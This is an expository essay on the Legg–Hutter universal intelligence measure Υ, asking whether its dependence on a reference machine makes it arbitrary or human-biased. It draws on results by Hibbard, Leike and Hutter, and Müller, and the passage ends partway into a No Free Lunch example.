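# Universal intelligence and human bias: whether a formal measure can be free of human-centred assumptions, and whether goals can be specified neutrally

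## The universal intelligence measure and the claim that it is free of human bias

The universal intelligence measure is a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a computer program, a single number for how intelligent it is. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the mid-2000s. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the full statement. The measure, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is roughly an agent's average success over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more.

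Legg and Hutter wanted to measure intelligence in any kind of mind, and they described their measure as "in no way anthropocentric", meaning that it gives no special place to human abilities, interests or opinions. Critics dispute this, usually by pointing to something in the formula that a person still has to choose. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still relies on the measure to give some formal grounding to the idea of a machine more intelligent than large organisations of people.

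### Why tests for people do not transfer

The best-known test of machine intelligence uses human conversation as its standard. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as an "imitation game" in which human judges hold typed conversations, and the machine passes if they cannot reliably tell it from a person. To pass, a machine needs a detailed model of what people know and how they think. It also has to hide abilities that people lack, such as multiplying large numbers instantly, and making a few typing mistakes helps. Legg and Hutter repeat the common complaint that this makes the game a test of humanness. They also mention a contest in which a human failed because one judge thought no person could know so much about Shakespeare.

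IQ tests do not require imitation, but psychologists designed them for people. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, on a scale with an average of 100. A relative scale is not much use for machines if some outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the field changes every year. Some of the tasks, such as mental arithmetic and remembering digits, once looked like hallmarks of intelligence but are trivial for a computer. More seriously, a good score is meaningful only if the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose routines for answering IQ questions. Unlike a person, a program could be exactly that, and get a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything else. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier short paper by Legg and Hutter, called human tests "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. Millière and Rathkopf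 (2024) say much the same of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They argue that the methods of experimental psychology rely on assumptions about how humans typically operate, and that there is no reason in advance to expect those assumptions to hold for a model.

Researchers who test animals have long faced this problem. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a tester who relies on visual tasks will underrate them. Testers also cannot explain a task to a rat, so they give it food when it does the right thing and let it work out the rest. Legg and Hutter adopted this use of rewards to test machines.

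### From a sentence to a formula

They began with ten definitions of intelligence from the psychological literature and condensed them into one of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The rest of the work defines "agent", "goals", "environments" and "wide range" precisely.

An *agent* is anything that receives signals and responds with actions. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Its rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far, is its *policy*, π. An *environment*, μ, is whatever produces the signals. At each step the environment sends an observation and a *reward*, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going; the agent acts; the environment responds; and so on without end. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Since the environment determines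 what earns reward, the goal is part of the environment, and the measure has no separate term for it. (Whether a number can stand in for a goal is a dispute in its own right.)

Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar or nothing is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are loaded so that each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is best, and an intelligent player who started out guessing 1 would eventually notice and switch. Legg and Hutter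 want to capture this ability to switch, so they use many environments rather than one.

An agent's success in a single environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Without some restriction this total could be infinite, since the coin game pays out for ever. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but somebody has to pick the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence. So they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The coin game breaks this rule, but it can be fixed, for example by letting the first round pay 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, a pattern that Legg and Hutter use in other examples. With fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 can then expect a total of 1/2. A player who guesses at random can expect 1/3, and one who always guesses 0 can expect 1/4.

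Legg and Hutter include every *computable* environment that obeys the cap. An environment is computable if a program can work out the probability of each observation and reward from what came before. This allows for chance, since a very short program can give the odds of a coin toss even though no program can predict a run of tosses. The set of these environments, E, is infinite, so they can't use a plain average, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

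They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program that loops a trillion times will print it. A trillion digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. In symbols:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

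Here p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the *reference machine*, in effect the programming language on which the lengths depend. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then its success in each environment, times the weight of that environment, added up over all of them:

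Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every μ in E

Υ lies between 0 and 1, because no V is above 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights have this limit because the reference machine is required to have no valid program that is the beginning of another. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an object. Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a defect in a definition. Practical tests would have to approximate Υ, as statisticians approximate a perfect test of randomness by checking a sequence for a long list of patterns.

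### Which agents score well

Legg and Hutter's formula gives a higher score to a learner they call "basic" than to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The basic learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random.

This ranking is due to the weights. Deep Blue does well only at chess, and chess takes many bits to describe. Suppose the shortest program for it is 500 bits long. Perfect play then adds at most 2^(−500) to Deep Blue's score, which is a decimal point followed by 150 zeros and then a 3. The basic learner cannot play chess, but it can learn that one button gives a reward and another does not, and environments with regularities of that sort have short programs. A modest gain in a single 20-bit environment outweighs all of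 chess many times over. Legg and Hutter argue for this ranking without calculating it, and they have to assume that a chess machine does badly at everything else. That assumption is reasonable for Deep Blue, which would have needed human help even to cope with a change in the rules.

Legg and Hutter use two environments to illustrate why they expect a more capable agent to have a higher Υ overall. In the first, an agent receives a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner keeps no record of its last action, so it cannot learn to alternate, whereas an agent whose table covers the last two steps can. The second environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a much larger reward than resting. An agent that looks one step ahead stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs,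 while an agent that looks two steps ahead learns to climb. Legg and Hutter count it in the measure's favour that it ranks simple agents as most people would.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years before, ranks highest on the measure. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), so more complex environments start out less probable. It revises these probabilities as observations come in, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. No computer can run AIXI, and it does not outperform every other agent in every environment. In the coin game with fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 will do at least as well, because AIXI first has to learn what the coins are like. Genewein and colleagues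 explain that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the given weighting. Its first place is therefore not independent evidence for the measure, since AIXI maximises the same sum that Υ measures, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

### What Legg and Hutter claim

Legg and Hutter list the properties that a good test or definition of intelligence should have, and use them to compare Υ with ten rival proposals. The list includes *unbiased*, *objective* and *universal*, which are similar terms with different meanings. A measure is unbiased if it favours no particular culture or species, and objective if it does not rely on subjective assessments, such as the opinions of human judges. It is universal if it is not anthropocentric.

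Legg and Hutter's entry for Υ under "universal" reads in full, "Universal intelligence is in no way anthropocentric." Their entry under "objective" says only that Υ depends on no subjective criteria. Neither entry gives an argument, but the one under "unbiased" does. The writer of an ordinary intelligence test has to decide which problems to include and how much each one counts, and these decisions reflect the writer's culture and theories. Legg and Hutter base their test on computation instead. Every model of computation proposed so far has the same expressive power, which suggests that computation is fundamental and not the invention of any culture. They say that taking all computable environments and weighting them by complexity avoids defining intelligence by reference to any culture or species. But they concede, "Unfortunately, we have not entirely removed the problem." Changing the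 reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and they had found no elegant way to single out one machine as the right one.

"Universal" has other meanings in this literature. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, find two in Legg and Hutter's project: the measure covers a wide range of environments, and the agent is an abstract decision maker that could be a human or a machine. A measure could be universal in both senses and still favour people. An example would be a test made up of a hundred thousand tasks from human workplaces, open to both humans and machines.

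The same few pages contain both a flat denial of human-centredness and an admission of leftover bias. Legg later maintained both positions. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) still introduce Υ as a "mathematical, non-anthropocentric definition", and in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg called the choice of reference machine unresolved. The denial and the admission are consistent only if a measure can depend on a free choice without being anthropocentric.

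### Human origin, human advantage and arbitrary choice

"Human bias" in this debate covers at least three complaints: that the definition came from human sources, that its content favours humans, and that it rests on arbitrary choices, which nothing in the theory settles. These complaints are logically independent. For example, driving on the left is an arbitrary rule that favours nobody, while the Turing test favours humans deliberately, because it measures resemblance to a human.

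The definition clearly came from human sources. Legg and Hutter head their list "Ten definitions of human intelligence", and it includes definitions from David Wechsler, the American Psychological Association, and Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test. The features they extracted were an individual dealing with an environment, success at some goal, and learning in the face of the unexpected. Some of the agreement comes from the selection, since they say they grouped these ten together for their similar perspective, and they go on to discuss definitions that fit less well. They could not simply drop the human origin, because their main reason for calling Υ a measure of *intelligence*, and not just of earning reward, is that they formalised a mainstream definition step by step.

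Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, think that this sort of inheritance does real damage. They argue that the traditional understanding of intelligence contains many undisputed assumptions that create an anthropocentric bias, and that this bias prevents a general theory of the behaviour of people, machines and anything else that acts intelligently. *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, an article in *AI and Society*, similarly criticises current conceptions of intelligence and calls for a "heliocentric" view, presumably one without humans at the centre. Arjonilla and Kobayashi go further and blame the inherited assumptions for the failure to achieve artificial general intelligence, AI with something like the breadth of human ability. That claim looks weak after the rapid progress that Genewein and colleagues describe, much of it from models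 that learned from text written by people, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

One could argue against Υ that the experts on Legg and Hutter's list were defining intelligence in people, so a feature their definitions share may belong either to intelligence or to people. Legg and Hutter removed the obviously human features, such as speech and eyesight, but abstraction doesn't remove an assumption that no one has noticed.

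The single scale may plausibly be such an assumption. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that using a weighted sum over environments assumes that all forms of intelligence are comparable along one dimension. There is some evidence for this in people, since those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a correlation that the psychologist Charles Spearman called g, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter discuss g in their survey and find that defining intelligence as a general factor behind all kinds of performance fits their own emphasis on generality. But g is a pattern in human test scores, and machines need not share it. Genewein and colleagues expect that particular AI systems may have jagged profiles, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Legg and Hutter could answer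 that one can average any set of scores, correlated or not, and that they wanted a single number to compare agents directly. That is true, but it remains unclear how much one can learn from the average about an agent with a jagged profile.

The general reply to Arjonilla and Kobayashi is that a concept's origin does not fix its content. Legg said as much to a French journalist, Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, when he described human intelligence as one specific case of a more global concept. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes an idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that supports Legg. Carnap called it "explication", which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is more useful to science, and he allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old. In one of his examples, the everyday word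 "fish" once included whales and seals, but the zoologists' replacement excludes them. Another example is temperature, which began as what feels hot or cold to human skin. Physicists now explain it by the motion of molecules, and nobody thinks the temperature of a star is biased towards humans.

This reply is right that a human origin does not prove a human bias, but it does not prove the absence of one either. The comparison with temperature also makes Υ look somewhat better than it should, because physicists had a large body of measurements to guide them away from the everyday notion, and Legg and Hutter had nothing comparable for non-human intelligence. Carnap also required the new concept to fit most of the cases in which people had used the old one, so ordinary human usage still counts. Chen appeals to that usage against all definitions based on success across environments, including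 Legg and Hutter's. Chen says such definitions are too broad because they risk counting viruses that infect several species, or the nearly indestructible microscopic animals called tardigrades, as intelligent. The objection seems fairer to loose talk of "adaptation" than to Υ, since hardiness alone would not enable a tardigrade to learn which button gives a reward. Chen's complaint that the definition has moved too far from the human concept is the reverse of Arjonilla and Kobayashi's.

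On its face, Υ does not favour humans. The formula contains no term for people. Its signals can be any symbols, so an agent gets no credit simply for having language, hands or eyes, and it does not have to convince a judge. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high. A person should cope with extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so some learning algorithms might do better in more complex environments. They pose this as a question and add that the answer is hard to know without experimental results. A mediocre human score would not show that Υ is neutral, because a measure can favour humans and still give them a low score. Υ is neutral only if no part of it gives an agent extra credit for being like us, and that depends on which environments carry the most weight.

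Legg and Hutter concede that their measure involves an arbitrary choice, which is the language used to measure simplicity. They have an argument, whether good or bad, for favouring simple environments, and Genewein and colleagues still insist that this weighting is "not an arbitrary choice". But they grant in the same report that the choice of machine, and therefore of language, may matter in practice. A free choice of language does not by itself favour anyone, but somebody has to make it, and a person could easily settle on a language in which familiar, human-sized problems happen to have short descriptions. The arbitrary choice would then be human-centred, and how much harm it did would depend on how far a change of language can move the scores.

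## How the choice of reference machine changes who counts as intelligent

Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the reference machine, but they took some comfort from a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, the *invariance theorem*. Take two universal machines, U and U′. Each can run anything that any computer can run, so some program makes U′ imitate U, much as an interpreter lets a computer run a language it was not built for. To produce an environment on U′, one can put this interpreter in front of the environment's shortest program on U. The total length goes up by the length of the interpreter, whatever the environment is. The same trick works in the other direction. If c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters, then:

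|K_U(μ) − K_U′(μ)| ≤ c, for every environment μ

For long objects this is a strong guarantee. If the shortest program for a file has ten million bits on one machine, and the interpreters are a few hundred bits long, the file has about the same complexity on the other machine. Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies such program lengths, therefore tend to treat the choice of machine as unimportant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

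Υ, however, uses complexity as an exponent. A shift of c bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 2^c, which is about a thousand if c is 10, and an agent's whole score can rise or fall by the same factor. In the worst case a change of machine lowers the leader's score by that factor and raises the other agent's by the same factor. Agent A is therefore certain to stay ahead of agent B only if A's score on U was more than 2^(2c) times B's. In that case:

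Υ_U′(A) ≥ 2^(−c) × Υ_U(A) > 2^c × Υ_U(B) ≥ Υ_U′(B)

Leads of that size hardly ever exist. One of the computable environments gives the full reward whatever the agent does. If its shortest program on U has 10 bits, every agent scores at least 1/1,024. No score is above 1, so no agent can score more than 1,024 times as high as another, and the guarantee applies only if both interpreters are shorter than five bits.

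Rankings can also flip between machines that look equally reasonable. Suppose one environment pays the agent for repeating its previous action and another pays for changing it. Machine U has a built-in instruction for "same", and on it the first environment costs 2 bits and the second 5. Machine U′ has an instruction for "different" instead, and the costs are 5 and 2. Agent A always repeats itself and agent B always alternates, so each collects a total reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Leaving every other environment out of the sum, the scores are:

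| | A, which always repeats | B, which always alternates |
|---|---|---|
| On machine U | 2^(−2) = 1/4 | 2^(−5) = 1/32 |
| On machine U′ | 2^(−5) = 1/32 | 2^(−2) = 1/4 |

A is eight times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and the ratio is reversed on the second. A three-bit difference is enough to cause this reversal, and it is hard to see why either "same" or "different" should be the more basic instruction.

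### Machines built to order

Anyone who is free to design the machine can go much further. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a single environment of one's choice can make up nearly the whole measure. For any environment μ and any number ε above zero, however small, there is a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies:

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

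So success in μ counts for one half, and success in all the other computable environments together counts for less than ε.

The proof constructs the machine, in a version that uses one bit fewer than Hibbard's. It starts with an ordinary universal machine U and a number n large enough that 2^(−n) is below ε. The new machine reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is a 1, it stops reading and runs μ. If the program begins with n zeros, the machine discards them and runs the rest as U would. Any other program does nothing. The new machine is still universal, because any program for U works on it with n zeros in front. It also satisfies the rule that no valid program is the beginning of another.

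On this machine μ has a one-bit program, so its weight is 2^(−1), or one half. Every other environment's program is n zeros longer, which multiplies its old weight by 2^(−n). The old weights added up to at most 1, so the new weights of these other environments add up to at most 2^(−n), which is less than ε. For ε = 0.01, seven zeros are enough, since 2^(−7) is about 0.008.

Now let μ be chess, which adds almost nothing to Deep Blue's score on an ordinary machine. On the chess machine, Deep Blue scores close to 1/2 if it wins nearly all its games, and a simple learner that always loses scores less than 0.01. Hibbard showed that changing the machine can also lower AIXI's rank. One can list the ways AIXI may behave in its first few steps and define an environment that gives no reward for that behaviour and full reward to some other agent. If a new machine puts this environment in the one-bit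 slot, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This is consistent with AIXI ranking first, because the outscored AIXI is defined by the old machine, and the new machine defines a different one.

Counting environments is not quite enough to tell a fair reference machine from a rigged one such as the chess machine. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under mild conditions, every measure built as a weighted sum over environments is equal, up to a constant factor, to success in one single environment. That environment works like a lottery: it secretly draws one of the others, with odds given by the weights, and then behaves like the one it drew for the rest of the game. The chess machine is rigged because its lottery nearly always draws chess. Deciding how varied the draw should be already requires a view about which weights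 are reasonable.

Hibbard (2011) concluded in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the published version of the proof, that Υ needs some constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased.

### How AIXI can come last

Hutter co-wrote the most damaging analysis, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper allows a slightly larger class of environments than Legg and Hutter did, and it discounts later rewards instead of capping the total, but neither change matters much here. It mostly uses universal priors instead of machines. Its basic tool is a short lemma showing that one can move almost all of a universal prior's weight onto one favoured environment and still have a universal prior, as long as every other environment keeps a little.

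In their simplest favoured environment, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 at every step for ever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 for ever. If this environment has 0.999 of the weight, any agent whose first action leads to heaven has an intelligence above 0.999, while any agent that goes to hell scores below 0.001. The agents' abilities to learn, plan or work things out can change their scores by at most 0.001.

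This is enough to rig the measure against AIXI. Given an AIXI built on an ordinary prior, one can choose the reference machine so that AIXI's first action leads to hell. AIXI then scores at most ε on the resulting measure, while the best agents score at least 1 − ε. Leike and Hutter label this corollary "AIXI is Stupid for Some Υ".

Their other main construction, the *dogmatic prior*, changes AIXI's prior but not the measure. It starts with any computable policy π, sensible or not, and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, it receives zero reward forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture only ε/2.

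An AIXI with this prior follows π as long as the expected future reward from π is above ε. Suppose ε is 0.01. The agent then assigns a probability of about 99% to the environment that punishes departures from π. Departing would earn nothing in that environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099. Following π has an expected reward above 0.01, so the agent follows it. The agent never learns that departures would go unpunished, because while it follows π, the punishing environment and the original mixture produce exactly the same observations.

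It also follows that for any version of the measure, some AIXI built on a different universal prior scores within ε of the lowest possible score. The dogma in its prior is a computable policy that does about as badly as possible. In the other direction, any computable policy comes within ε of the top score on some version of the measure, because the top agent there is an AIXI that imitates it. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy of doing nothing. This second result is a little weaker than it sounds, since the top score on that measure may itself be low. Doing nothing comes close to the top score partly because the dogma has lowered it.

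Dogma can make AIXI perform badly even on an easy task. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each it gets wrong, and the dogma makes AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns a third of the available reward, less than it would earn on average by tossing a coin. This problem disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because a threat about later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

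That exception helps explain why the invariance theorem works so much better for prediction than for action. A pure predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly, so the data gradually correct a bad prior. The number of mistakes it makes on a computable sequence has a bound that depends on the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine shifts that bound only by a constant. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct it. Even in prediction, the constant may matter. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on tasks drawn from one machine's prior and tested on tasks from another's. The guarantee keeps its form, but its allowance for the error remaining after training grows by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million if c is 10.

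Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems rules out following the practice of algorithmic information theory and accepting only those comparisons of agents that come out the same on every machine. It shows that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had proved this of AIXI years before, and it had seemed to be a merit that did not depend on the machine. The proof for every policy is short. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. There is an environment that leads up to that point and then forever rewards any agent that acts like π and punishes any that does not, so the rival does worse there.

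Together with Hibbard's proposition, this means that no strict ranking of two agents by Υ holds on every reference machine. If A outscores B on one machine, there is still an environment in which B does better than A. On a machine that gives that environment the one-bit program, with enough padding, B outscores A. This applies even to the rankings of simple learners that Legg and Hutter used to show that the measure agrees with common sense.

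### Attempts to rule out rigged machines

The natural response is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting the machine's size, measured for instance by the number of states and symbols in its table of instructions. They expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found that "natural" choices did not much change the order of their simple agents.

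A size limit excludes the chess machine, because its instructions have to contain the rules of chess. It helps less against simple rigging, such as heaven and hell or the dogma of doing nothing, which each take only a line or two to describe. The limit also requires a way to measure size. Counting states and symbols makes sense for Turing machines, but other models of computation, such as the lambda calculus, don't have a table of these to count, and a different measure might rank the machines differently.

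A second proposal is to accept a machine only if it can imitate an ordinary machine U with a short interpreter, and U can imitate it with a short one too. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these lengths for their dogmatic machine and for the *indifference* machine, which makes all agents equally intelligent. The indifference machine is designed for agents that act for a fixed number of steps, m. Each of its programs begins with m arbitrary bits, which are used to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All the scramblings have equal weight, so the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect its score.

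| Machine | Bits needed to run it on U | Bits needed to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The requirement works well against the indifference machine. If agents live for a million steps, the bound on the second translation is a million bits. It is much less effective against the dogmatic machine, because the second translation takes only 7 bits when ε is 0.01 and 10 bits when ε is 0.001. The first translation is long only if the policy is complicated, and "always take the first action" is a simple policy. A rule strict enough to exclude this machine would probably exclude many unobjectionable ones as well. Leike and Hutter have a more basic objection, that the requirement "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine". Someone still has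 to choose U, and if U is the chess machine, the chess machine meets the requirement with an interpreter of length zero.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. They could still write programs in any language and use interpreters to translate them. In a theory of prediction, where the constants only loosen a bound, this may be enough. For Υ, agreement would make published scores comparable, as agreement on the metre did for lengths. But unlike a change from metres to feet, a change of reference machine can reverse the order in which two agents rank.

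Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most ambitious attempt to find a natural machine without having to pick one. It starts with a string of a million coin tosses. On a decent machine, the string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so the chance that a random program prints it is about 2^(−1,000,000). Suppose a bad machine prints this string when it reads 0, and behaves like the decent machine on whatever follows a 1. The chance is then at least a half. Both machines are universal, and the usual theory treats them as equals.

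Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only one bit to imitate the decent one, while the decent machine needs the entire million-bit string to imitate the bad one. Perhaps, then, unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate. To measure this, Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit. The machine then treats the rest of its input as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine if it is also universal. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, whatever the starting point, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. One could then use them to average complexity over all machines instead of choosing one.

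The walk has no stationary distribution, because it can drift away and never return. Müller showed this by constructing an endless series of universal machines, each a slightly altered copy of the one before. The chance of moving from the first to the second is 1/2, from the second to the third 3/4, then 7/8, and so on, so a walk that enters the series has at least a 28% chance of staying in it for ever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus.

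Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares, but then one has to choose the collection. Müller proved that no single collection can be *the* natural one, because one can relabel all the outputs of a working collection by some computable rule and the result works equally well. Müller also thinks, but has not proved, that this ambiguity will defeat every attempt of this kind, because there is always more than one way to encode things as strings. For example, a physicist describing a box of gas can list the positions of the particles first or the velocities first, and neither order is more natural. The argument applies quite directly to Υ, since Legg and Hutter define the complexity of an environment as the complexity of its number in a list, and one can order the list in many ways. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that in its own theory of agents that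 are part of the world they predict, basing the prior on complexity replaced one arbitrary choice with another, that of the machine and the encoding. The paper avoids this problem by proving its central theorem for every choice, but one cannot do that for a ranking by Υ.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) reaches a related result from machine learning by putting a weighting over all universal machines and averaging their predictions. The average is always equivalent to the predictions of some single universal machine, and every universal machine's predictions can be obtained from such an average. Averaging therefore leaves the same range of options and replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weighting. Young's system can adjust the weighting in response to data, which suggests letting experience select the machine. But a measure of intelligence built this way would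 require someone to choose whose experience to use. A collection of human writing would presumably favour machines on which the things people write about have short programs.

Another option is to drop the weights and judge agents by their long-run performance. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration to AIXI's method. Whichever reference machine is used, BayesExp's performance, averaged over time, approaches that of the best possible policy from its current situation. But an agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where even the best policy achieves very little and is easy to match. BayesExp itself has to take some actions even when it predicts that they are likely to have extremely bad results. Few people would call that intelligent, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a better standard would be.

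### Many kinds of intelligence

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the reference machine could be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence and different machines may measure different kinds. To measure chess intelligence, one would choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. On this view, Hibbard's construction is a method for making specialised tests.

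This position is coherent and makes good sense of the mathematics. A chess rating and a driving test can rank people differently, and nobody is troubled by that. But accepting the position means giving up the single scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. If chess intelligence is as good a kind as any other, then Deep Blue was intelligent, though in a way that gets little weight under Legg and Hutter's preferred reference machines.

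The suggestion also allows too many kinds of intelligence. Any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, so there would be a kind of intelligence for which doing nothing earns a nearly perfect score. Most people would say that this isn't intelligence, and they may well be right, but they would then need a rule for deciding which machines measure intelligence, which Müller and the others could not find.

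In the same paper, Alexander and Hutter favour machines that treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. Alexander and colleagues consider this symmetry as one candidate for an inherently desirable property, though they describe such properties as elusive. They also point out that a universal machine is in effect a programming language, so the question is what makes a programming language good, apart from its users' preferences.

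### Arbitrary choice or human bias

None of these results shows that Υ favours people. The specially chosen reference machines give the highest score to Deep Blue, to an agent that does nothing, or to any agent that happens to press the right button first. If a person's behaviour amounts to a computable policy, some machine gives that person a score close to the maximum, but the same is true of a thermostat. Leike and Hutter call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", though in the terms used here, they and Hibbard proved that it is arbitrary.

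People could still introduce bias when they choose the reference machine. The usual objection to the rigged machines is that they are unnatural, and people judge this by looking at them. Müller introduces the decent machine as one that "we might judge as 'simple'", and Leike and Hutter write that their own bad machines "should be considered unnatural".

This judgement has a partly objective basis. Müller's bad machine has a million random bits built into it. A program that makes the decent machine imitate it must include those bits, so it is about a million bits longer than a program for the reverse. A non-human mathematician could discover this too. But the difference is this clear only when a lot of information is built in. Two small machines, one with an instruction for "same" and one with an instruction for "different", may need equally long programs to imitate each other, yet a few bits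 are enough to reverse a ranking. Legg and Veness had to choose one machine for their practical test of Υ, and anyone else who wants an actual score must do the same.

Where mathematics doesn't settle the choice of reference machine, people will probably choose the one whose language looks simplest to them. That could give humans a modest advantage. Someone who finds copying, counting and alternating simple will like a language that expresses them briefly, and will also tend to notice and use these patterns in an unfamiliar environment. But many quite primitive learning programs also pick up such patterns, so the advantage need not be limited to humans.

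Hibbard openly accepts some of this in his own remedy. He replaces the abstract machine with an ordinary programming language and sets a minimum and maximum length for the programs, so that a few tiny environments can't dominate. He represents actions and observations as numbers, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers and predict it by noticing that one situation is close to another. He says that this skews the environments towards the physical world, and holds that any definition of intelligence ultimately rests on intuitions people gained by using their minds in that world. A bias towards the physical world isn't necessarily a bias towards humans, since crows and robots have to cope with the same world. But an ordinary programming language does introduce a human bias, because people designed it for the problems they wanted to solve.

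Measuring how much any of this helps humans would require an experiment that tests both people and learning programs on environments drawn from each of several small machines, some that people find elegant and some that they find ugly. If people did better, relative to the programs, on the elegant machines, a preference for natural machines would be a bias towards humans. If the gap stayed the same, the choice of machine would still be arbitrary, but not anthropocentric.

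## Why environments cannot all count equally, and what the preference for simplicity assumes

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, although equal weights look like the natural meaning of neutrality. If environments could be weighted equally, nobody would need a reference machine.

The need for a finite total restricts every other weighting too. If the weights add up to 1, at most a billion environments can weigh a billionth or more, so past some level of complexity every environment must weigh less than that. As Hibbard points out, the weights have to approach zero as complexity grows, and all but a tiny part of any agent's score comes from a finite number of environments. Some preference for simple environments over immensely complex ones is therefore unavoidable, but the finite total does not determine where that preference starts or how steep it is. For example,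 a weighting could peak at programs of a million bits and decline only after that.

Equal weights do become possible once the list of environments is finite. They then cause a different problem.

### Equal weights and the No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, once, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. An environment is then just a statement of what each button pays, and there are four of them:

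| Environment | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither button pays | 0 | 0 |
| Only left pays | 1 | 0 |
| Only right pays | 0 | 1 |
| Both buttons pay | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

If the four environments have equal weights, every agent averages 1/2. An agent that presses left gets the reward in two of the four, as does an agent that presses right, and an agent that tosses a coin has the same average.

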